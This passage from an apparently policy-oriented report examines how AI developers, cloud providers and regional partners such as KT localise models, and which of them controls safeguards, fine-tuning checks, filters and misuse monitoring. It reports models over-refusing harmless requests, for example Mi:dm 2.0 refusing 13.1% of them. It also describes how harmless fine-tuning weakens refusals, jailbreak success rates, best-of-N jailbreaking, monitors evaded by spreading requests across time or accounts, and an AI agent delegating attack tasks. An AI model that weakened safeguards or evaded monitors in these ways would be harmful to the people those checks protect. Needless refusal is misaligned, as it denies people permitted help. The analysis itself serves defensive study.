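The red lines apply to the Estonian version, but it is less clear whether the consumer rules do. Institutions that subscribe to OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu have their own administrators, and the 2025 Model Spec only encourages such administrators to follow those rules. A school could therefore add a slant of its own, even though OpenAI might have to keep the facts balanced in any material it adds. OpenAI did not say who wrote or approved the Estonian settings.

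Even an ordinary curriculum involves choices about facts. Suppose a student asks about the Soviet annexation of Estonia in 1940. The chatbot could use simple words for a 12-year-old, follow the order of the national textbook and answer in Estonian or Russian. If the rule on the balance of facts applied, the Russian answer would have to give the same account as the Estonian one. A teacher could check this by asking in both languages and comparing the answers with ordinary ChatGPT's.

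OpenAI promised to share more of what it learned from localisation. Its February article includes no results from the Estonian pilot and no guidance on whether parents who object to an answer should complain to the school, the Estonian government or OpenAI.

### The version for the UAE government

A more contentious project came to light on the day OpenAI published its policy. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government.

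Unnamed sources told Semafor that the chatbot would accommodate the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This single account of the government's wishes does not show that OpenAI had agreed to them. The companies were still working out the details, and Albergotti wrote only that the finished version "may come with content restrictions".

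Training a new model for each country would cost too much, so OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to local markets through post-training, which changes the behaviour of an existing model. If OpenAI did this work for the UAE itself, it would know what political content it was training into the model and could not later say that a partner had made the change without its knowledge.

OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE. It would adapt that version to Emirati law and tell users when their requests triggered a restriction. In Albergotti's example, someone who asked about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violated local law. OpenAI's rules require a notice like this in consumer ChatGPT but not in a version that a government runs, so a civil servant using the government's version might not learn that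 an answer was incomplete.

A regional partner can sometimes resist a government's demands, or at least warn the developer about them, but G42 is poorly placed to do either because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, also bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. To enforce a red line in the UAE, OpenAI might have to confront a government with close ties to one of its investors.

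On 2 November 2026, OpenAI and organisations in Abu Dhabi signed four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM, describes a project to translate government policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The first pilot already covers food imports. The models run in data centres inside the UAE.

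Two of the other agreements cover the oil company ADNOC and the sovereign investor Mubadala. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fourth is a five-year deal between OpenAI and G42's subsidiary Inception42 to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. Inception42 will contribute applied AI work and consulting, which makes it an integrator for large Emirati organisations.

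Neither report mentions a specially tuned ChatGPT, a political line or content restrictions, so the version Semafor described may have gone ahead, changed or lapsed.

The permit project has a clearer public division of responsibility than the chatbot did. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement leads and governs the project. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they remain accountable for the final decision. The project also raises fewer questions about free expression, because the system applies regulations to an importer's paperwork and doesn't need to discuss politics.

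### Adapting to local law, and the free-expression objection

OpenAI argues for localisation partly because few countries can develop frontier models themselves. Most must adapt a foreign model or use a weaker one, and OpenAI reports that governments want systems they can help build, not just a translated interface. A company that ignores local law also risks losing the right to operate, and Facebook, Google and Apple have long removed content to stay in some countries. Many of these laws have wide public support, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial or rules that protect the identity of victims of sexual crimes. A developer that followed only American speech law everywhere would impose one country's choices on all the others.

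The free-expression objection is that a restriction can be legal and still unjust. A system that can hide a victim's name can also hide a report of police torture. Censorship may also be harder to notice in a chatbot than in a search engine, because a search engine that removes a page still shows others to compare, while a chatbot writes a single fluent answer with no visible gap. Making a chatbot promote a political line goes further than removing content, because the chatbot then argues the government's case to each user in private and can respond to their doubts.

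Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media. Models are somewhat unpredictable, and users can jailbreak them. Open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone, and dissidents could distribute versions of their own. Users in countries with strict censorship might abandon restricted chatbots for these models. But jailbreaks and alternative models mainly help people who already suspect that a chatbot is withholding something, because someone who asks a routine question and believes the answer has no reason to look further.

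The value of OpenAI's compromise therefore depends largely on the notice. A user who learns that part of an answer was removed to comply with the law can look elsewhere, if that is safe, or at least treat the answer with caution. This makes the case for adapting consumer ChatGPT reasonably strong. The case is much weaker for a government chatbot that promotes a political line, because OpenAI does not require the government to disclose that it does so. OpenAI could largely fix this by requiring the notice from partners whose products serve the public.

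### SOTA K, a GPT-4o for Korea

Commercial partners localise models too, mostly for reasons that have little to do with censorship. In September 2024 the Korean operator KT signed a five-year partnership with Microsoft to develop AI services for Korea using OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's smaller Phi models. According to The Korea Times' *KT to debut Korea-specific AI model with Microsoft next year*, KT soon began training GPT-4o on Korean textbooks, encyclopaedias, news articles and literature. The partners planned to invest about 2.4 trillion won, and KT expected 4.6 trillion won ($3.4 billion) in additional sales over five years.

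KT launched the result, SOTA K, on 29 September 2025, a few months later than planned. KT argued that existing models relied too heavily on English data and reflected too little of Korea's language and society. SOTA K could handle honorifics, dialects and the vocabulary of fields such as law and finance, and KT reported that it beat GPT-4o on KT's own Korean tests.

According to Asia Business Daily's *KT and MS Launch 'SOTA K', an AI Model Tailored for Korea*, KT secured the Korean data and worked with Microsoft to adapt the model. KT planned to use SOTA K in its own consumer business first, to verify its performance and stability, and then offer it to other companies. Several organisations had already tried it. The insurer Meritz used it to summarise policy terms and draft scripts for call-centre staff, and Yonsei Medical Center used it to prepare patient guidance from medical data written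 in a mixture of English and Korean.

Neither newspaper reports that OpenAI, which trained the underlying model, took part in adapting it. They also don't say whether KT or Microsoft ran the fine-tuning, or on whose machines, so it is unclear whether OpenAI saw the Korean training examples or the finished model.

A partner that fine-tunes a model also depends on how long the original stays in service. KT, which fine-tuned GPT-4o, could reuse its Korean data with a newer model but would have to repeat the fine-tuning and the safety tests. It is unclear what KT did with SOTA K when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, or how much notice its business customers received.

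By October 2026 KT was preparing to release a larger model of its own, Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, with 120 billion parameters. 안 (2026) reports in *KT, 1200억 파라미터 '믿음 K 3.0 프로' 이달 출시* that customers will be able to run Mi:dm K 3.0 models on their own premises and offline. The article does not mention SOTA K. Because KT develops Mi:dm itself, no foreign company can retire the model or cut off access to it, but KT must also do the safety work that OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

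KT's original argument for a Korean version of a foreign model has weakened since 2025. Researchers at Seoul National University tested Korean and foreign models on 9,396 questions in Korean, and foreign models came first in all seven areas, according to 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. Their lead over the best Korean model was 3.7 percentage points in basic science and 23.6 in common sense and contextual reasoning. KT's Mi:dm 2.0 scored 86.65% on understanding literature, the highest of the Korean models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 98.76%.

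The researchers tested an older generation of KT's model, so Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro may narrow the gap. Even so, a company that mainly wants good Korean may no longer need a specially adapted model. It may still want one that reflects Korean law, keeps data in the country or stays available when a foreign government intervenes, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5.

### KT's safety board and supplier pledge

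KT reviews its AI products internally before release. Soonmin Bae, KT's Chief Responsible AI Officer, describes the process in *Advancing Responsible AI*, an interview from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The teams behind each product must appoint a responsible-AI officer, who takes it through an impact assessment and a safety evaluation. KT documents each step. The Deployment Safety Board, which brings critical AI decisions to KT's top executives, then reviews the product.

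In an earlier report, from October 2024, KT wrote that it would release a low-risk system and keep monitoring it. If the risk and the potential for misuse were high, it would postpone the release until it had made the system safe enough. KT also works with an independent red team and planned to publish a model card for each system it released, listing intended uses, inappropriate uses and known limits.

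KT sets rules for its suppliers too. Every partner that helps develop or operate an AI model or service must sign a pledge, as part of its contract, to follow KT's responsible-AI principles and guidelines. In the usual flow-down clause, the supplier sets rules for the regional partner. Read literally, the pledge would cover Microsoft's work on SOTA K, but Bae does not mention Microsoft or OpenAI. KT also trains its partners in AI ethics because awareness is still low, which suggests that it had smaller contractors in mind.

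All of this is KT's own account, though some of it is candid. On a four-level GSMA questionnaire, KT rated itself at the top level in several areas but at the third for risk strategy. Bae explained that a higher rating would require proof that KT's measures worked across different situations over time. GSMA does not report how many products the board has delayed or rejected, or whether it reviewed SOTA K, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the board is.

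### Which duties KT, Microsoft and OpenAI have made public

The table shows what is public about the three companies' duties for SOTA K. KT's testing, approval and monitoring procedures are those it describes for all its AI products.

| Duty | Public information | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying Korean data | KT secured it | Who checked it for harmful or biased material? |
| Adapting the model | KT and Microsoft worked together | Who ran the training, and did OpenAI review the result? |
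| Testing before release | KT assesses its products and uses an outside red team | Did Microsoft or OpenAI test SOTA K? |
| Approving release | KT's Deployment Safety Board reviews products | Could Microsoft or OpenAI block a release? |
| Monitoring use | KT monitors systems after release | Who can read the prompts of KT's business customers? |
| Enforcing the red lines | OpenAI applies them to every deployment of its models | How would OpenAI learn that KT or a customer had crossed one? |
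| Retiring the model | Nothing about SOTA K | Who must warn KT's customers, and how early? |

KT's 2024 report describes its cooperation with Microsoft on responsible AI only as an exchange of knowledge and best practices, which gives neither company a specific duty. The contracts between KT and Microsoft, and between Microsoft and OpenAI, may well contain the answers to the questions in the last column.

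An insurer or hospital that buys a model like SOTA K can ask KT those questions and write the answers into its own contract, but its policyholders or patients cannot. They may not even know that KT, Microsoft or OpenAI had any part in the response they received.

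## Which safeguards each party controls

KT, Microsoft and OpenAI could each make SOTA K safer or less safe in different ways. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse some requests, and whoever ran the fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken those refusals. As the company behind the product, KT could write the system prompt, add filters and choose its customers. Most adapted models likewise have several safeguards against harmful answers, and different companies control them.

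### Refusals trained into the model

The developer trains a model to refuse certain requests before any partner gets access to it. Anthropic tests whether Claude follows its usage policy by giving it requests that clearly violate the policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Anthropic's own models grade the answers, and people check the grading.

Refusals depend on the model's weights, so they stay with the model on any cloud and in any app. They can also work on requests that nobody has phrased before. But the model has access only to the conversation, so it can't tell whether someone who asks for a sample fraud message wants to train bank staff or defraud pensioners.

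Jailbreaks often defeat trained refusals. In KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), the company's Mi:dm 2.0 model responded safely to 92.4% of harmful prompts. KT also tested the model with about 30,000 adversarial prompts, nearly all in Korean, that used 38 jailbreaking tactics. Mi:dm 2.0 gave harmful answers to 36.7% of them. The three other models in the test, two from LG and one from Meta, did so more often.

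A partner can also weaken refusals by fine-tuning the model, sometimes unintentionally. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that neither side is well placed to notice. The partner may know too little about the original model to find the risks it has added, and the developer can't predict every change partners will make.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

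In 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM showed that fine-tuning could weaken the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, ten training examples chosen to do damage, at a cost of less than $0.20, made the model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Common, harmless datasets also weakened the model's safety to some extent, so a customer could do this by accident.

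Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in the training examples more likely. In a typical business dataset, every example pairs a question with a helpful answer, and nothing rewards the model for refusing. The adjustments can therefore disturb the parts of the model that produce refusals.

How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety depends partly on which questions the dataset contains. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers took 100 harmless examples and rewrote each question in four ways, from one the model would usually answer to one it would usually refuse, but kept the harmless answers. Training on the questions the model tended to refuse weakened its safety more, because each example taught it to answer a question it would otherwise have refused. Training on the original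 questions left its safety score almost unchanged.

The hypothetical operator's customer-service records probably contain many such questions from subscribers, including how to track a child's phone, unlock a second-hand handset or get into a dead parent's account. Staff answer them after checking the caller's identity. A model trained on these conversations may learn the answers but not that the identity check came first.

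Fine-tuning a model on questions that don't resemble harmful requests can also weaken its safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful material did.

### Fine-tuning in regional languages

An operator that localises a model usually trains it in one language and may run its safety tests in another. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied how much the choice of language affects safety. They generated 1,000 harmless English questions and answers and translated them into eight languages, including Hindi, Portuguese and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time. They evaluated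 357 models in total, counting repeat runs and different settings.

They measured safety by counting how many of 440 harmful requests each model complied with, in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. Native speakers checked the translated requests. Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the English requests before fine-tuning, 65.5% after fine-tuning in English and 76.8% after fine-tuning in Hindi. A gentler training setting reduced the increase, but compliance still rose to about 44% in both cases.

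An operator that tested only in English could miss a loss of safety in other languages caused by fine-tuning. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But in the English tests, the same model generally became more cautious after fine-tuning in languages other than English. Scores on a knowledge test weren't a reliable warning either, since they often stayed steady while safety changed.

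The direction of the change also varied. Some of the Qwen models refused more after fine-tuning, and the smallest may simply have deteriorated. To look for a cause, Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. English fine-tuning usually moved it furthest, but often left the model's behaviour closest to the original. Fine-tuning in the other languages typically caused smaller shifts, after which the Llama models tended to comply more, while Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B tended to refuse more. These correlations don't let an operator predict how its own fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour.

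*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) tested a case very close to the hypothetical operator's. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese, much as a company might for a support assistant. They then used an automatic filter, Qwen3Guard, to check the model's answers to 291 harmful requests. The filter flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% after. They detected no change in English.

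When the researchers left out the Korean training data and used only English and Chinese, the filter still flagged just over 18% of the Korean answers, so the Korean data was not the cause. The model also refused fewer harmful requests in Swahili, which was never in the training data. An operator that fine-tunes a model for one market might therefore weaken its safeguards for speakers of a minority language there.

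Part of the measured rise in harmful answers was an error in the filter. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found more harmful answers after fine-tuning, but the increase was only about 40% to 75% as large as the filter's. A fourth reader, one of the researchers, detected no increase. After fine-tuning, the filter also flagged more of the model's answers to harmless questions, which suggests it was reacting partly to a new writing style.

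Nikkumbh and colleagues tried two repairs, both using 47 refusals written by the original model. SafeGrad, a method that adjusts training steps when they conflict with the example refusals, cut the Korean increase from 12.7 percentage points to 4.4. Adding five copies of each refusal to the training data reduced it further, but the model then refused more harmless requests. An operator could easily copy this second repair but would need to test for needless refusals afterwards.

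All these models are far smaller than GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence of how SOTA K behaved. But the 2023 results on GPT-3.5 Turbo show that a large commercial model can have the same weakness. KT would have needed to test SOTA K in Korean before and after fine-tuning to find out whether it had this weakness.

### Checks on fine-tuning jobs

When a developer or cloud provider runs the fine-tuning, it can inspect the training data, the finished model or both. The partner supplies the data but cannot set the standard for passing these inspections.

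Microsoft checks both the customer's training data and the fine-tuned model. A 2025 version of its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the process for GPT-4o and other OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Before training, a classifier checks the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds too much, the training job fails. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers in those four categories are too frequent. Microsoft stores only whether the model passed for deployment.

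OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including self-harm instructions, propaganda and advice on illegal acts. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that falls short and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests.

Amazon Bedrock runs automated tests too. The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warns that a job can fail if the model's responses are inconsistent with its developer's licence or policies, but it doesn't list the test categories or thresholds. AWS may bill the customer for the failed job, whereas Microsoft doesn't charge for training runs that fail its checks. AWS may also run its classifiers on a fine-tuned model in use, and it can suspend a customer that doesn't respond to questions about possible violations.

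These checks work best against obviously harmful data. They are much less likely to catch a dataset of harmless examples that weakens refusals in one language, because the examples contain nothing to flag. Testing the finished model could reveal the damage, but only if the tests use that language. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft specifies the languages of its tests in these documents, so a Korean partner whose model passes has no assurance that it was tested in Korean.

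More thorough audits still have trouble with accidental damage to a model's safeguards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigates fine-tuning jobs. The agent caught 56.2% of deliberately harmful jobs, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, but had difficulty detecting subtle, unintended weakening.

The checks can also block legitimate work. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, described an organisation that needed violent examples to train a classifier. Microsoft had approved changes to the organisation's content filters, but the separate check on training data still rejected the job. A partner could run into the same problem if it wanted to build a filter for local hate speech or add refusals of harmful requests to its training data.

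Safety check results are not always consistent either. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once passed the check now failed with the same settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had made a change to prevent this.

OpenAI is now closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

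Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o. For that model, Microsoft has therefore taken over the safety check from OpenAI. Another partner that followed KT's route would have to pass Microsoft's tests, and OpenAI might never see the result.

When a partner fine-tunes open weights on its own machines, as Orange planned to do with gpt-oss, no outside company checks the fine-tuning. Orange could test for harms that matter in Senegal or Mali and set any threshold it chose, or it could skip the tests.

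### The system prompt

The company that builds the product writes the system prompt and can make it stricter or looser in minutes. The hypothetical operator could tell its chatbot never to ask for a PIN and to send anyone worried about a text message to the bank's fraud line. It could also tell the chatbot to answer every question without warnings. The developer's training limits how far the chatbot follows such an instruction, though not with perfect reliability.

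A system prompt is only text that the model reads along with the user's message. The model may follow it inconsistently, particularly in a long conversation, and a user may get the model to ignore or reveal it. For this reason, Anthropic suggests that companies consider stronger restrictions in the product itself, such as offering a limited set of prompts or letting Claude consult only documents that the company already has. The bank could replace the open text box with ten common questions about fraud. That version would be much harder for criminals to misuse, but it would not help customers who have other questions.

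### Input and output filters

A filter is independent of the model, so it can still work after fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. But it can use only the text it checks and any other information the operator supplies.

The cloud provider usually supplies the filter, and its customer, here the deployment partner, decides how to use it. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* explains that customers can define unwanted topics, set filtering thresholds and choose which sensitive information to remove. Microsoft turns on default filters for OpenAI models on Azure, covering categories such as hate, violence and attempts to override the model's instructions, and customers can configure all of them. In both cases the partner can weaken the filter by raising a threshold, and its own customers, such as the bank, may not know.

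KT built its own filter, SafetyGuard, which has two parts. Prompt Guard screens what users write for jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to make the model reveal its instructions. Content Guard screens the model's answers. One version labels them safe or unsafe. Another rates the severity of violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm from 0 to 3, so a children's service can set stricter limits than one for adults.

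KT built the safe-or-unsafe version from Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta had made from Llama 3.1. KT subtracted Llama 3.1's weights from Llama Guard 3's and added the difference to a Korean version of Llama. This transferred much of Meta's safety training to a model that was better at Korean. KT then trained the filter on 29,547 pieces of Korean text, about half of them unsafe, from a dataset that included slang, euphemisms and altered spellings. It cut the text into lengths that grew by 100 characters at a time, so the filter could stop a harmful answer while the model was still generating it.

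KT measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful. A perfect score is 100.

| Filter | KT's own test (7,342 items) | Public Korean ethics test (29,146 items) |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGuard, after Korean training | 98.38 | 97.75 |
| SafetyGuard, before Korean training | 91.62 | 94.80 |
| Kanana Safeguard, a Korean filter | 93.45 | 80.20 |
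| Llama Guard 3 | 82.05 | 83.29 |

SafetyGuard's scores barely changed when it judged answers while the model was still writing them, but Kanana's fell to 73.94 on the public test. The public test is the better evidence, because KT wrote the other one using the same risk categories as its training data. Korean training also helped less on the public test, raising scores by about 3 points, compared with 7 on KT's test. Half the items in each test are unsafe, but a far smaller share of real users' requests are harmful, so a larger share of the filter's alarms would be false.

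KT also contributed to Azure's content filter, which Microsoft controls. It led the work on Korean safety data and helped align the labelling guidelines and tune the model. KT reports that the filter's F1 score for Korean improved by 49.05% in internal tests, but doesn't give the starting score. Other companies that use Azure in Korean may benefit from KT's work, although only Microsoft can decide whether to keep the filter up to date.

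### A filter built from regional rules

Most multilingual filters apply one list of harms in every country. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead built their dataset, *BabelSafe*, from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions. They used GPT-5 to extract rules from each document in its original language, then generated examples of requests and answers that broke or respected those rules. The dataset has about 51,000 examples in 13 language settings, including separate settings for France and French-speaking Canada.

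Five AI models labelled each example, and the researchers kept the examples on which at least four agreed. In a sample, human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time, so some labels may be wrong or open to dispute.

The researchers used part of the dataset to train two versions of a filter called BabelGuard. The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, can check text against a written rule supplied alongside it. If the law changed, an operator could change the rule without retraining the filter.

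The test requests had three levels of difficulty. At the middle level, shown in the table, harmful requests hid a violation inside what looked like official or professional business. For comparison, the researchers wrote harmless requests that mentioned the same dangerous subjects. The hardest level added text designed to get harmful requests past a filter.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
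|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard, 7 billion parameters | 97% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI | 72% | 0% |
| BabelGuard, 1.5 billion parameters | 57% | 5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 21% | 2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 4% | 0% |

Qwen3Guard, which overestimated the damage in the Korean fine-tuning experiment, missed nearly everything here. Nemotron Safety Guard also did poorly, although its developers trained it on 386,661 culturally adapted examples in nine languages (*CultureGuard*, 2025). A filter adapted to a country's language and customs may still fail to detect violations of its rules.

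The comparison favours BabelGuard, which was trained on examples made in the same way as the test. The researchers also gave the larger BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each request. A filter in a real product would have to check many rules at once, because no one can tell in advance which one a user will break. The larger BabelGuard did much worse on the models' answers, catching only 49% of the harmful ones.

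The hypothetical operator might not be able to use BabelGuard, because its 13 settings do not include Hindi, Bengali, Malay or Swahili. AI regulations are also unlikely to describe this month's fake bank messages, so the operator would still have to write its own rules about local fraud.

### Missed harm and needless refusals

A filter usually scores each text and blocks any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Because harmless requests are much more common, wrongly blocking even a small share of them can affect many people.

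If the operator's chatbot received 10,000 requests like those at BabelSafe's middle level, 100 of them harmful, the larger BabelGuard would catch 97 of the harmful requests and block 1,881 harmless ones. The smaller version would catch 57 and block 495. Both would make far fewer mistakes on ordinary questions about phone bills, but questions about fraud resemble fraudulent requests. A strict filter could turn away a pensioner who pasted in a suspicious message and asked if it was real.

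Training a model to refuse requests involves a trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. In KT's tests, Mi:dm 2.0 was safer than the LG and Meta models on harmful prompts, but it refused 13.1% of harmless ones, while the other models refused none. KT treats this as a problem to fix. When training SafetyGuard, it collected extra harmless examples to discourage unnecessary blocking.

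A better filter can reduce both missed harm and false alarms. On the difficult requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught more harm than the smaller BabelGuard and raised fewer false alarms. But every filter still needs someone to choose its threshold, and on Bedrock and Azure the partner normally does this. The partner gets complaints from annoyed customers every day but may never hear from a fraud victim.

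### Country restrictions and customer checks

A partner can't lawfully add to the countries that the developer and cloud provider allow, but it can undermine their restrictions by admitting users without checking where they are. The developer and cloud provider may know only the partner's business address. They can't tell whether a subscriber is using the app from a permitted or restricted country if the operator's servers make every request. Blocking foreign internet addresses helps, but a virtual private network can disguise a user's location. The operator could also check the SIM card's registration.

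The partner also controls most checks on individual customers. Anthropic advises companies to consider requiring an account before people use Claude and to explain which uses are permitted. It also suggests that they warn, slow down or suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. This is guidance, and partners decide how much proof of identity to require. If a partner lets anyone open an account with a throwaway email address, a suspended fraudster can return within minutes.

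### Blocking one user instead of the whole partner

A developer that knows only the operator's account can't block one fraudulent subscriber without cutting off the rest. The operator can solve this by attaching a per-user identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each subscriber but does not reveal the person's name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which means putting it through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone could still identify a hashed phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match, but the operator can prevent this by adding a secret value to each number before hashing.

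When a subscriber breaks the rules, the developer blocks that subscriber's identifier and continues to serve other subscribers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page describes this for GPT-5. After a violation that OpenAI detects with high confidence, all future requests with the same identifier return an error. The operator can look up which subscriber the identifier belongs to and investigate, so OpenAI never needs the subscriber's name.

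OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers choose whether to supply user identifiers. For models with cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an entire organisation's access if it detects suspicious activity and the organisation has not supplied identifiers. If the organisation has supplied them, OpenAI may revoke access only for the user concerned. This rule applies to organisations without zero data retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI does not store prompts and answers. Anthropic says that identifiers help it pinpoint violations more precisely.

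Every company in the chain has to pass the codes on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how software developers can send them through its gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter, another gateway to many companies' models, hashes the codes again before passing them on. All requests from an account that arrive without a code share one identity. Similarly, if the hypothetical operator gave the bank a single code, one dishonest customer could get the entire bank blocked.

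The system depends on the operator's honesty and care. A blocked subscriber who opens a new account gets a new code, so OpenAI tells companies to prevent this. It also warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. Mistaken blocks are awkward to correct because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The operator could restore an innocent subscriber's access by issuing a new code, but it could do the same for a fraudster who is a paying customer.

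If the operator uses Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't receive the requests and so can't block a code itself. AWS sends the operator an abuse report with a few prompt IDs and expects a reply within 24 hours. The operator must then find the person responsible, which is difficult if it never turned on Bedrock's logging (off by default).

### Control in each arrangement

The table shows who normally controls each safeguard in the five arrangements between developers and partners.

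| Arrangement | Trained refusals | System prompt | Filters | Countries and customers | Blocking one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled subscription | The model's developer | App company | App company | App company; operator chooses who gets the offer | App company |
| Resale through a cloud | Developer | Cloud customer | Cloud provider supplies them; customer adjusts them | Developer and cloud provider set countries; customer checks its users | Cloud customer |
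| Model inside a partner's product | Developer | Partner | Partner, plus any from the developer or cloud provider | Developer sets countries; partner checks users | Partner; also the developer, if it receives identifiers |
| Fine-tuned model on a managed service | Developer, then the partner through its training data; the service can block the result | Partner | Partner, plus any from the service | Developer and service set countries; partner checks users | Partner; also the service, if it receives identifiers |
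| Weights on the partner's machines | Partner, once it has the weights | Partner | Partner | Partner, within the law and the licence | Partner |

The hypothetical operator controls more of these safeguards with each step down the table. If it moved its chatbot from Claude on Bedrock to open weights in its own data centre, it could adapt every safeguard to local fraud and the local language. But it would lose the automated tests, default filters and abuse reports that other companies had provided, and would have to build replacements before subscribers used the new version.

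## Who keeps the records and looks for misuse

Refusals and filters mostly work on one request or one conversation at a time. Some misuse is visible only across a longer series of them, so to find it a company has to keep a record of what users asked and how the model answered. The developer, the cloud provider or the partner could keep that record. Whoever keeps it may be able to read the conversations of people who have never heard of that company.

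### Misuse that no single request reveals

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters in August 2026. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or an IT department might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

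Such evidence adds up over repeated requests. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker's account is three times as likely as an ordinary one to send a certain kind of suspicious request. A monitor raises an alarm when the probability that an account belongs to an attacker passes 50%. The odds start at 1 to 999, and each suspicious request triples them.

| Suspicious requests considered together | Odds that the account belongs to an attacker | Probability |
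|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 243 to 999 | 19.6% |
| 6 | 729 to 999 | 42.2% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 999 | 68.6% |

A monitor that has a record of the first six requests raises an alarm at the seventh, but one that discards each request after checking it gets 0.3% all seven times and never raises an alarm.

An attacker can still stay below the threshold by spreading the requests out over time or across accounts. If the attacker sends one request a week, a monitor that looks back 30 days finds at most five of them, which gives a probability of about 20%. If the attacker sends four requests from one account and three from another, the probabilities are 7.5% and 2.6%. Cross-account detection tries to connect such accounts, for example by looking for nearly identical prompts.

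The calculation treats each request as independent evidence, but real requests are seldom independent. A bank's security team asks suspicious-looking questions all day, so this monitor would soon flag the team as planning an attack. Someone who knows the account may have to review the alert.

Other kinds of misuse also leave evidence spread across many requests or sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking as a reason for keeping records. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A thief with a stolen login may send requests that each look ordinary. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your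 data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Zero data retention

Many businesses ask their provider for zero data retention, so that it keeps no record. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff cannot review the content either. One exception is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

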